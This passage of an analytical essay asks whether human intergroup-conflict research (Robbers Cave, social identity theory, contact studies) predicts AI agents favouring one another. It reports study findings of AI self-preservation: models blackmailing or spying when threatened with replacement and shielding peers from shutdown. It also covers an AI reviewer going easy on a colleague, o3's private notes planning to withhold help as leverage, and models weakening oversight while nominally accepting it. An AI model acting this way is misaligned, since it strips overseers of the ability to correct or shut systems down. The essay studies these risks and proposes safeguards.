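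In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang describes three stages of behavior: resisting changes to a model's own preferences, resorting to blackmail or espionage when threatened with replacement, and protecting other models. This order is useful for organizing the findings, but it doesn't establish that one behavior leads to another. Potter and colleagues do report one connection between these behaviors, that models tried harder to preserve themselves when a peer was present. A peer's presence could strengthen a model's sense of having something to protect, but this isn't sacrifice, since the model was protecting itself.

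Misplaced loyalty is a problem for a company that uses one AI system to check another, even if the checker would be just as loyal to a human. An agent that protects any colleague it has worked well with is a poor judge of that colleague. The company could choose a checker that has never worked with the other system and hide records of past cooperation from the checker. This would probably reduce the problem but not remove it, since models sometimes protected even uncooperative peers. A person should still make the final decision about a shutdown.

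## Competition, status and threat between groups

An agent can protect another AI system without being hostile to people. Premise 5 is that competition with humans, or lower status than theirs, would turn a division between AI systems and humans into conflict. *Realistic conflict theory*, which Muzafer Sherif did most to develop, holds that groups become hostile when they want something that only one of them can have. Tajfel and Turner accepted this but thought it incomplete, because groups at the bottom of a very unequal society often show little hostility toward those at the top.

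### Robbers Cave

Sherif tested his theory at summer camps for boys. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists three of them, in 1949, 1953 and 1954. The last, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, became one of the most famous studies in social psychology. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) is the original account.

The 22 boys were about 11 years old and did not know each other. Staff brought them to the camp in two groups and kept the groups apart for about a week. During that week, each group hiked, swam and chose a name, one the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. Staff then announced a tournament with prizes for the winning group only. Within days the boys were trading insults, burning each other's flags, raiding cabins and fighting.

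After the tournament, the staff brought the groups together for meals and films, but this gave the boys more chances to fight. The staff then set up *superordinate goals*, Sherif's term for goals that both groups want and can reach only together. These included fixing a failed water supply and pulling a broken-down truck. Hostility declined over several days of such tasks. At the end of the tournament, Rattlers had chosen about 6 percent of their friends from the other group, and Eagles about 8 percent. By the end of the camp, the figures were 36 and 23 percent.

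The shared meals went badly even though the tournament was over, so ending the competition was not enough to end the hostility, at least not within a few days. The shared tasks seem to have helped, but most friendships were still within the boys' own groups. Sherif also had no comparison camp where the boys simply got more time to calm down.

### The experimenters as a third group

Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that the experimenters were a third group in these camps. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) describes how staff supplied matches for burning flags, were present while boys planned raids, and in both 1953 and 1954 inflated one team's score to increase the rivalry. At Robbers Cave, O. J. Harvey selected athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. He later said that the staff let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared that the homesick boys would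 go home if they lost, ending the experiment.

The 1953 camp is more damaging to the theory. The boys all spent time together before the staff divided them, and some lost new friends to the other team. The groups competed, but according to The Psychologist they showed sportsmanship and helped each other instead of becoming enemies. When a winning team congratulated the losers, a senior counselor called them "soft". Staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. One boy found a staff notebook, which confirmed a rumor that the camp was an experiment in making them fight. Sherif wrote the study off as a failure.

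Tajfel and Turner cited Sherif's camps as evidence that conflict between groups easily breaks up friendships between individuals. The 1953 camp suggests that friendships made before the division can survive it. Australian Book Review summarizes Perry's later book as arguing that Robbers Cave was a biased attempt to confirm a hypothesis rather than test it.

The theory may still be right. Tajfel and Turner list other studies that support it, and *Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) notes that manipulation in one experiment doesn't make the theory false. But the camps support a narrower claim than the textbook one. Competition led to hostility when the adults in charge rewarded winning, ignored misconduct and discouraged good manners, and even then it did not do so reliably.

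A company that deploys AI agents alongside its staff would be in the experimenters' position. It decides whether agents and employees compete for the same budget, what it rewards, and whether anyone objects when one side spoils the other's work. If conflict broke out, these decisions would be at least as good an explanation as the agents' group identity.

### When low status leads to conflict

Realistic conflict theory treats prestige as one more scarce resource, so it predicts that low-status groups will resent high-status ones. Tajfel and Turner pointed out that many low-status groups had instead accepted their rank, but by the 1970s this was changing. Black Americans, French Canadians, Maoris in New Zealand and the Welsh were rejecting the low opinion of their groups, and often becoming more militant about their political and economic aims. Many were materially less deprived than before,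 so new hardship could not explain the change. Tajfel and Turner thought that people had begun to question the ranking itself, and that this revived dormant conflicts over resources.

How members of a low-status group respond to their status depends on what they believe about the ranking. If they think individuals can move into the higher group, for example through talent or hard work, dissatisfied members will try to move up on their own. Tajfel and Turner call this *individual mobility*. It may improve a person's position without changing the group's status.

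If members think they can't leave, they can try to change how the comparison comes out. Tajfel and Turner call this *social creativity* and illustrate it with an experiment by Gérard Lemaine, in which groups of children competed to build a hut. The group with worse materials planted a garden around its hut and argued that the garden should count. Groups can also take pride in a trait that others look down on, or compare themselves with a different group.

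The remaining possibility is *social competition*, in which members act together to change the ranking. To do this, they have to imagine a different ranking, which is easier when the current one looks unfair or likely to change.

| Can members join the higher group? | How the ranking looks to them | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Individuals try to move up |
| No | Legitimate and stable | Members accept it or redefine the comparison |
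| No | Illegitimate or unstable, and especially both | Members challenge it together |

The account also predicts that dominant groups will defend their position once others question it. A challenge that begins as a wish for respect can therefore become a conflict in which both sides feel threatened.

### AI systems as a low-status group

An AI system can't become human, so individual mobility appears to be closed to it. An agent might earn wider permissions or a better role, but it would still be an AI system. According to the table, its response to lower status then depends on whether it sees the ranking of humans above AI systems as legitimate and stable.

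Models probably don't treat humans' higher status relative to AI as stable. Their training text is full of predictions that machines will overtake people, and for recent models it also describes AI systems that already do so in many fields. A model could easily describe a different ranking.

Legitimacy is harder to judge. Developers train models to accept human direction, and some explain why, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. But training text contains many stories in which humans exploit intelligent machines and the reader is meant to side with the machines. The theory predicts much less conflict if a model applies the developers' reasons to its own situation than if it applies the stories.

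This argument uses only one plain fact, that AI systems can't become human. The rest consists of assumptions about models:

- The model identifies with AI systems as a class. If it sees itself mainly as a reviewer on a project, the relevant ranking is between roles, and it may well be able to move up.
- It regards AI systems as having lower status. Tajfel and Turner define status as a ranking of perceived prestige. Humans have authority over AI systems, but a model could easily have learned to rate AI systems above people in knowledge or skill.
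- It is motivated to improve its group's standing. Evidence for a need of this kind is mixed even in people, and a model without it would have no reason to object to a low rank, except by imitating characters who do.
- It believes that the ranking is illegitimate or unstable.

Redefining the comparison deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of machine rebellion. A model could accept human authority but take pride in AI systems being more rational than people. It might then give human objections less weight without challenging anyone. This would weaken the oversight it had formally accepted.

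Researchers could test the status account by telling agents that humans may overrule AI systems on a committee, then having the agents vote on whether to keep the rule. They would vary whether the rule has a good justification or came from a coin flip, and whether it is permanent or up for review. The test would also need a version with two arbitrary groups instead of AI systems and humans, because agents might oppose a baseless rule whoever benefits from it.

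### Scarcity in a society of agents

Lee tested whether scarcity makes group bias worse. His 20 agents belonged to two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticize or offer an alliance. Fixed rules then adjusted how much the two trusted each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under scarcity, an agent could cooperate or offer alliances on only two of every ten of its own turns. Lee ran each condition 20 times on each of six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

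The table shows how much more the agents trusted members of their own group than outsiders at the end.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, with scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

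Visible labels produced bias in all six models, and in each model the average gap was smaller under scarcity. In Falcon, though, strong mutual trust became slightly more concentrated within groups under scarcity.

Agents withheld small kindnesses from outsiders but did not become more hostile. Neither visible labels nor scarcity led to more criticism or gossip, so counting only how often agents criticized each other would have missed this bias. In one run, an agent trusted two others equally, but it complimented the one from its own group and politely greeted the one from the other group. In Falcon, average trust within groups was almost the same as when labels were hidden (0.670 compared with 0.671), but trust in outsiders fell to 0.624.

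The experiment doesn't refute realistic conflict theory, because the groups didn't compete for what was scarce. In the Robbers Cave tournament, one group could win only if the other lost. In Lee's simulations, nothing that a Tilon agent did reduced what a Kappa agent could have. Each agent acted only about 25 times in a run and could cooperate about five times in all, so the limit may also have reduced the bias mechanically by making the most valuable favors rare. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama hardly used the limited actions. A closer equivalent of the tournament would give a prize, such as extra cooperation, to whichever group did better.

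### A simulated town under threat

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which threat increased hostility. The paper distinguishes *realistic threat*, which concerns safety and resources, from *symbolic threat*, which concerns values and traditions. Twenty-five agents, divided into two arbitrary groups, lived in a virtual town for three simulated days. The software repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory that it did or did not feel threatened by the other group, in one or both of these ways.

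Realistic threat increased hostile actions, such as intimidating or disrupting members of the other group, and its estimated effect was about twice that of symbolic threat. When agents already faced a realistic threat, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference. Symbolic threat seemed to work by strengthening agents' preference for their own group, which then predicted more hostility. Realistic threat also had a more direct effect.

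When one group had 20 members and the other 5, the larger group was responsible for more of the hostility, especially when the groups lived in separate parts of town. The agents did not know the group sizes. Separation reduced total hostility, presumably because members of different groups met less often.

But these agents were playing people with human ages, jobs and personalities, so the results show how a model portrays threatened townspeople, not how a model that identifies as an AI would behave. The software also told the agents repeatedly that they felt threatened, rather than leaving them to recognize a threat themselves, which comes close to giving them a motive to act out.

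Abdurahman and colleagues chose a Mistral model because, in early tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either refused to produce negative behavior between groups or showed no hostility. That choice was sensible for studying human conflict, but it limits what the simulation can show about AI systems in general, because two widely used models would not act out the conflict even when told to feel threatened.

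In one of Chen's tests, described earlier, the threat was five rounds of attacks by the other group, presented in the agents' record of events rather than as a statement about their feelings. The attacks had no consistent effect on favoritism across the 15 OpenAI models. They raised GPT-4o's lead for its own group by 2.4 points and lowered GPT-5.1's by 2.0. GPT-6 Astra's stated identification with its group was much stronger after the attacks, but its treatment of group members it had never met did not change. Being attacked therefore did not reliably unite these agents, though they could retaliate only by withholding points, which is at most mildly hostile.

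### Poor groups that agents did not leave

Chen came closer to testing the status account by offering agents a free move between groups of unequal wealth. The three groups started with about 105, 55 and 5 points per member, and every agent could see everyone's wealth. Social identity theory predicts that members of a poor group will try to join a richer one if they can, but only 0 to 8 percent of the poor agents moved to a richer group, depending on the model.

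The theory's prediction failed here, but the result isn't decisive. Wealth is not the same as prestige, so the agents may not have thought that being poor lowered their group's standing. They also had nothing to gain immediately from moving. Still, if models don't follow the theory when they can move to a higher-status group, there is less reason to trust its prediction for AI systems, which can't make that move.

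Poor agents favored their own group more than rich agents did. On GPT-4.1, rich agents favored their own group by 1.2 points, those in the middle by 2.8 and poor agents by 5.5. Part of the difference arises because rich agents kept more for themselves and so had less to divide. Charity seems a less likely explanation. A poor agent that favors its group is giving to the poorest, but once agents had a history together, the recipient's wealth made no difference on most models.

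Showing agents the inequality in wealth did not generally make them favor their own group more. When Chen hid the wealth figures from GPT-4.1 mini, the margin by which it favored its own group rose from 4.0 to 6.7 points. Agents that could see the figures seem to have considered wealth as well as group membership.

The groups in Lee's and Chen's simulations had arbitrary names, and neither simulation contrasted AI systems with humans. The simulations show how models behave under scarcity or inequality, but ranking Tilon above Kappa doesn't involve the arguments about authority and fairness that surround humans and AI. Wang and colleagues did set agents against humans, and the bias disappeared, but their agents faced neither a threat nor a low rank. Premise 5 therefore remains largely untested for AI systems and humans.

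### How people treat AI systems

A conflict also depends on how the other side behaves. People might favor humans over AI systems, and a model could learn about this from its training text or its interactions. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues tested 500 Americans in 2025 with a version of Tajfel's task, reported in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. Participants judged whether a display contained more or fewer dots than a given number, then learned what another participant, an AI system in about half the cases, had supposedly answered. They then allocated resources using matrices like those Tajfel used in Bristol.

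Zhuang and colleagues predicted that people would discriminate more against an AI system than against a human. People favored a participant who had given the same answer as them, but they did so about equally for humans and AI systems. The two conditions differed by only about 0.05, with a margin of roughly half a point either way, on pull scores that can run from −12 to 12. People's trust in AI was unrelated to how much they discriminated.

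Nobody in this experiment chose between a human and an AI system, so it can't show whom people would favor if only one could benefit. The task also gave participants no reason to feel threatened. Realistic conflict theory applies to situations that do, such as when an employer is about to replace someone with an agent. Other studies that Zhuang and colleagues review found that people offer humans and virtual opponents similar shares of money, but may come to treat the two differently as they interact more. In one repeated game, people cooperated more with a machine partner than with a human one, though less so once they knew it was a machine.

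### Shared goals, contact and a common group

Most research on reducing conflict between groups concerns how they meet and what they do together. The *contact hypothesis* is the idea that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice. Gordon Allport, who proposed its best-known version in 1954, thought contact worked best when the groups had equal status in the situation, shared goals, cooperated and had the support of authorities.

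Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in 2006 and found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice, so variation in contact accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. In many of those studies, the correlation could arise simply because less prejudiced people seek more contact. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues looked only at studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. They found just 27, in which contact reduced prejudice by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations. Contact appears to help, but not enough to rely on it alone.

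In the simulated town, agents were less hostile in the hour after more friendly contact with the other group, even though the software kept sending them warnings that they were under threat. The contact arose on its own, so this result may partly reflect which agents were already in friendlier situations. *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (2024) used prompts that described positive, negative or no contact with members of various human groups. Training LLaMA 2 on unbiased answers to these prompts reduced its measured bias by up to 40 percent. But the training taught the model the desired answers without any actual contact, and the bias was between groups of people rather than groups of AI systems.

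Equal status is a hard condition for humans and AI systems to meet, because safety currently depends on humans being able to overrule AI systems. But Allport's condition requires equal status only in the situation where the groups meet, not in society as a whole. A human and an agent could contribute equally to finding a flaw in some software while the human keeps the right to decide what happens next. Shared goals are easier to arrange. A company could judge both agents and staff by how many customers' problems stay solved, instead of rewarding agents for closing the most cases and staff for finding agents' mistakes.

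Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed the *common ingroup identity model* to explain why cooperation helps. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) describes the idea as extending favoritism to former outsiders by bringing them into a larger group. In a 2001 study by Jason Nier and colleagues, Black and white interviewers asked white fans at an American football game for help with a survey. Roughly 60 percent agreed when a Black interviewer wore the colors of the fan's own university, but fewer than 40 percent did when the interviewer wore the other university's colors. For white interviewers, the colors made little difference.

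For an AI agent, the larger group could be a project team that includes people. The agent would not have to forget that it is an AI system, which would be a problem because users need to know what they are dealing with. The model also allows for a *dual identity*, in which people keep their original group identity while belonging to the common group. "An AI system on this team" describes an agent's position more accurately than "AI system" or "team member" alone.

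Putting humans and AI agents in a common group still leaves a boundary between that group and everyone else. An agent that favors its human colleagues may do so at the expense of customers or another department, and in Chen's experiments, calling the groups "teams" pushed favoritism to its maximum in two models. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed AI peers who were wrong about 17 percent of the time and humans who were wrong about 12 percent. A shared team label that closed this gap would make a model fairer, but it could make the model either more or less accurate. The model would be misled less often by AI peers if it followed both 12 percent of the time, and more often by its human colleagues if it followed both 17 percent of the time.

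## Where AI systems differ from human group members

Most of the research on contact and common groups is about people. A company that used this research to keep its agents and staff on good terms would be relying on premise 6, that findings about people hold for language models. The strong version is that models share the psychological mechanism that makes people favor their groups. The weak version is that models learned from human writing how group members behave, and that only the behavior matters, because an agent that lets another AI system's mistake through does the same damage whatever the cause.

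If the strong version is true, findings about humans should hold for models even in situations that nobody has tested or written about. The weak version supports fewer predictions, because a learned habit may appear only in situations that resemble the text it came from, and few texts outside fiction describe AI systems standing by each other. Later training can also change the habit.

### An evolved sense for alliances

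Human group identification may rely partly on an evolved ability to track who is allied with whom. In 2001, Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides showed participants an argument between two basketball teams, each with Black and white players, with a photograph of the speaker next to each remark. The participants then had to recall, without warning, who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers they have placed in the same category, so the mistakes showed how participants had sorted the players. When each team wore its own shirt color, participants confused teammates more often and players of the same race less often.

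*The correct way to test the hypothesis* describes this as the first experiment to reduce how much people sorted others by race, rather than just how much they stereotyped them. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and found a similar reduction. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that peaceful cooperation could also reduce sorting by race, while sorting by sex did not change. They conclude that people sort others by race only where race predicts who sides with whom.

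A language model has no ancestors whose survival depended on their allies, so it can't have acquired the ability to detect alliances the way humans did. Training could still have produced something similar, because keeping track of alliances helps a network predict text about feuds, teams and elections, but nobody knows whether it has. Chen's agents learned from a log how two groups treated each other, but every entry stated everyone's group, so the agents didn't have to work out who was allied with whom.

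Researchers could give a model a very long conversation between two teams, each including AI systems and humans, without naming the teams, and ask who said what. If the model mostly confused teammates with each other, it would be tracking alliances. If it mostly confused AI systems with other AI systems and humans with other humans, mixed teams might weaken the division between groups less in models than in people.

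### Childhood, membership and something to lose

Children respond to how others behave long before they can read about groups. *The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (2025) cites a study in which 14-month-olds were more willing to help people who had been helpful before. Models have no equivalent of this early period, in which a child depends on particular people and learns whom to trust. Training also leaves lasting habits, but a model is trained on millions of descriptions of groups before it interacts with anyone. Unlike a child, it might therefore start with stereotypes rather than relationships.

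An AI agent's memory is a fairly close substitute for lasting group membership. In Chen's experiments, a log of about thirty entries was enough to make many models favor their group. But this membership lasts only as long as the text that records it. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents gave an established member of their group about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. If someone deleted the log, an agent's old teammates would look like newcomers too, whereas a person couldn't so easily forget twenty years in a union.

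It is unknown whether a model has a continuing self with interests at stake. Agents can't spend the points they keep in these experiments, yet many models divide points differently when a prompt says they will lose something by giving. Describing a stake can therefore change what a model does, but this doesn't show that the model has anything to lose. It is also unclear whether the self would be the network, one running agent or a single conversation. Thousands of copies may keep running when one stops, and an agent that helps another copy of itself could be acting as an individual or as a group member.

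The strong version is therefore doubtful for any human finding that depends on upbringing, fear of personal loss or a need for self-esteem. It is more plausible for findings that require only sorting others into categories and remembering how they behaved, because models can do both.

### Models that know how the story ends

The weak version doesn't need a shared mechanism, but it does need evidence that models behave like group members outside experiments described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised the problem of prior exposure about an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues. In that experiment, agents met in random pairs and each chose a word from a short list, earning points if they matched. Whole populations eventually settled on one word, although each agent could see only its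 own past rounds.

Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that all players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing a result they could already predict. People can do this too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

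In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that one can learn from a textbook that players converge, but not which word they will converge on. Their populations of AI agents preferred some words to others even when each agent, tested alone, had no preference, and the preferences differed between models. A small minority of agents that always used another word could overturn an established convention. Some populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a shared word without any such minority.

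When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models how many opponents they faced, every answer was "one". Two players should stick with their first match, but if everyone in a population did this, different pairs would be stuck on different words. Their reply is convincing on these points. A memorized ending can't account for the results, though the reply doesn't show that agents adopt conventions for the same reasons as people.

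Barrie and Törnberg would like a completely new game, but researchers would then have no human results to compare with. A more practical solution is to use a familiar game and choose at random the norm on which the theory's prediction depends. Chen's reversed norm, where agents favored the other group after seeing their own group do so, is already close to this. Researchers could go further by drawing a different rule for each society at random, such as giving outsiders exactly 7 of 10 points or favoring whichever group acted last. A model could not have learned from any publication which rule its society had drawn. Social identity theory predicts that agents will follow the rule more closely when their own group follows it than when only the other group does.

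Recitation is also a smaller problem for the weak version than it seems. An agent that favors other AI systems because it has read that group members do this still favors them. A bigger problem is that the agent may recite only when a task looks like an experiment, in which case experiments exaggerate the bias. They could also understate it, if a model recognizes a test of fairness and behaves unusually well.

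### Simulated societies that fail basic checks

Recognition is one of six problems that Zhou, Huang and colleagues looked for in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025). They argue that agents in a simulated society should differ from each other, really interact and have memory. They also argue that the prompt should not push the agents toward the result or let them guess the hypothesis, and that researchers should compare the outcome with data from real people. In a 2026 version, they checked 576 studies from 350 papers and found that 91 percent of the studies broke at least one of these rules.

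When Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models the instructions from each study, the models correctly identified its purpose 65 percent of the time. For studies of conformity, the figure was about 84 percent. In an earlier check of 39 papers, older models identified the purpose 51 percent of the time overall. Zhou and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the problem of models recognizing a study's purpose grows with capability. The two checks covered different papers, though, so the increase may partly reflect which studies they included.

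They also repeated five published experiments with better controls. In one, agents had seemed prone to believing fake news that fit their views, but the original prompt had told them to show this bias. Without that instruction, the share of believers fell from 56 to 33 percent. Another experiment tested the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 61 percent of outcomes fit this idea, compared with 34 percent when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. In the conversation version, an agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other usually commented on the situation and kept both friends. This matters for premise 5, because agents that readily take sides when a prompt lists the relationships may be less inclined to do so in conversation.

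Zhou and colleagues chose five studies that broke their rules, so these can't be used to estimate how many of the 576 would fail. One of the five, on how friendship networks grow, gave much the same result after the changes. But some studies of group bias have similar weaknesses. Agents in the simulated town were told that they felt threatened, and the conformity experiment with AI and human peers used scripted votes instead of a discussion. Zhou and colleagues found that agents followed the crowd less often when a discussion replaced a summary of votes, so the extra influence of AI peers might also change in a real conversation.

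The rule that simulated agents should differ from one another matters less when the question is how AI systems will behave, rather than how well they imitate people. A village of identical agents is a poor model of a human village, but a company may deploy fifty copies of one model, and the lack of variety in an experiment would then match the real deployment.

### Training that changes what models learned

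Models trained on much the same text behave differently in groups, so human writing alone doesn't determine their group behavior. Some newer models ignored group labels completely, while others gave nearly everything to their own group. Cooperation varies just as widely. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models trained to reason at length often failed to maintain cooperation in games where conventional models succeeded.

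In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), helping others had no downside for an agent, yet 39 percent of the private notes that OpenAI's o3 wrote before acting contained explicit plans to withhold help, for example to use it as leverage. None of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. Extra reasoning can also change behavior without any new training. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o became 58 percent less likely to cooperate when it had to reconsider its first decision. These differences are larger than one would predict from human writing alone.

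A defender of the weak version could answer that later training often restrains a learned habit without removing it. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, was fair among copies of itself but took sides after seeing others do so. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim, because human writing then shows only what a model might do in some context. Finding out how easily the behavior appears requires testing that particular model. Later training could also strengthen group behavior, for example if developers reward agents for working as a team.

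### A hundred copies of one model

Other differences between models and people could make group effects stronger. Suppose 100 people each have a 10 percent chance of favoring their own group, and each decides independently. On average 10 will, and the number will usually be between about 4 and 16. If 100 copies of a model always decide identically, and there is a 10 percent chance that they all favor their group, the average is still 10, but the actual number is always 0 or 100.

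There are also cases in between. If *n* agents each favor their group with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of their decisions, the number of agents that favor their group has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). The last column of the table shows how many independent decisions an observer would need to estimate the average as precisely as these 100 allow. This number is *n* divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*.

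| Correlation between decisions | Average number favoring their group | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent people) | 10 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| 1 (identical decisions) | 10 | 30.0 | 1 |

Among 100 reviewers, even a correlation of 0.1 between their decisions more than triples the spread in the number of biased decisions, compared with independent reviewers. An organization can usually cope with 10 biased decisions out of 100 because the other 90 people can notice and object. It loses that check if all 100 reviewers make the same biased decision.

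Copies of the same model can make different decisions because models choose their words partly at random. If each copy has a separate 10 percent chance of favoring its group, 100 copies will produce about 10 cases of favoritism, as would 100 people with the same chance. But something in the situation can also trigger the bias in all the copies at once. A developer therefore learns more from testing a model once in each of 100 situations than from testing it 100 times in one.

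In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how alike copies of a model are by asking 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a color or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match another participant or avoid matching. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

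| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other's answer | 31% | 72% |
| Avoid the other's answer | 4% | 27% |

Copies of the same model were much better than people at giving matching answers, but much worse when they had to give different ones. Even two different models agreed 36 percent of the time when they were free to give any answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if both are accurate. A company that buys a second AI reviewer from another developer therefore gains some independence, but probably less than it expects.

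Testing one copy at a time can miss a bias that appears only in a group, as in the word-matching game. Agents can finish ten rounds of dealings in minutes, while colleagues might take weeks, and one agent can pass its whole log to another. But shared training makes some problems easier to fix. A developer who finds a bias can update every copy at once, which no employer can do with staff.

### Same reasoning or same side?

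Many copies of a model may help each other because each has separately reached the same conclusion, though an observer may think they are loyal to AI systems. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that the other participant was an identical copy, and others that it was a person. This changed what the models wrote about the other participant but hardly changed how often their answers matched. Copies can evidently coordinate without knowing that they are copies.

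A model that does know can also use this knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. *Defecting* (not cooperating) therefore normally earns more points. But suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *b*, and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *b* is above one half. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound, since your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

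*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models on this game. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it said that the other agent's decision-making was similar to theirs, six models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. In another version of the game, each player gained 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated. This lowered the break-even similarity to 20 percent, because 5*b* exceeds 1 above that point, and the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at lower levels too.

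In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and rarely by the welfare of both players. This suggests calculation rather than attachment, although the prompt had told them to maximize their own points. *AI and the Sense of Self* (2022) instead models identification as giving another's payoff some weight in one's own. In the original game, if you give the other player's points a weight *w* between 0 and 1, then when the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* to you and defecting is worth 3. When the other defects, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases if *w* is above one half, so you don't need to expect the other player to choose as you do.

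An agent could do both, but the two explanations lead to different predictions once researchers separate being an AI system from making the same decisions.

| The other party | If the agent reasons from similarity | If it identifies with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system that decides as the agent does | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A human who decides as the agent does | Cooperates | Has no special reason to cooperate |
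| An AI system that decides differently | Defects | Cooperates |
| An AI system that needs costly help and has no decision to make | Has no reason to help | Helps |

The last situation is the clearest test because there is no second decision for the agent's choice to match. Models that protected a peer from shutdown were in roughly this position, so reasoning from similarity doesn't easily explain their behavior. But they protected a human employee about as often, which doesn't fit a special attachment to AI systems either.

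In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven models across more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other player's decisions correlated with their own. Their apparent loyalty to copies came from expecting a copy to choose the same way they did.

Kundu and colleagues told models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which has no bearing on how anyone will decide. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when the score was high. This looks more like the effect of an arbitrary group label than like superrationality, though the models may just have read the score carelessly. People also tend to be more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

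*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) reports results that fit neither explanation well. Four models played a game in which each player could pay into a shared pot, and some prompts falsely said that the other player was the same model. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, models contributed less with a supposed copy than with "another AI agent". When both were instructed to be selfish, they contributed more with the supposed copy. Out of 10 points per round, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 fewer with a supposed copy under the collective instructions and 3.0 more under the selfish ones. These differences shrank to 0.5 and 0.1 points after the researchers reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the rules each round. If the models were attached to their own kind, the effect should not reverse with the instructions or nearly disappear with a new wording.

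When AI systems check each other, hiding labels won't stop copies that reason identically from overlooking the same flaw. Using reviewers that differ works better. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement fell when they gave copies different personal descriptions or paired different models, although pairing different models alone still left it well above the human level. For decisions where a shared mistake would be serious, at least one reviewer should be a person who hasn't yet seen the AI systems' conclusions.
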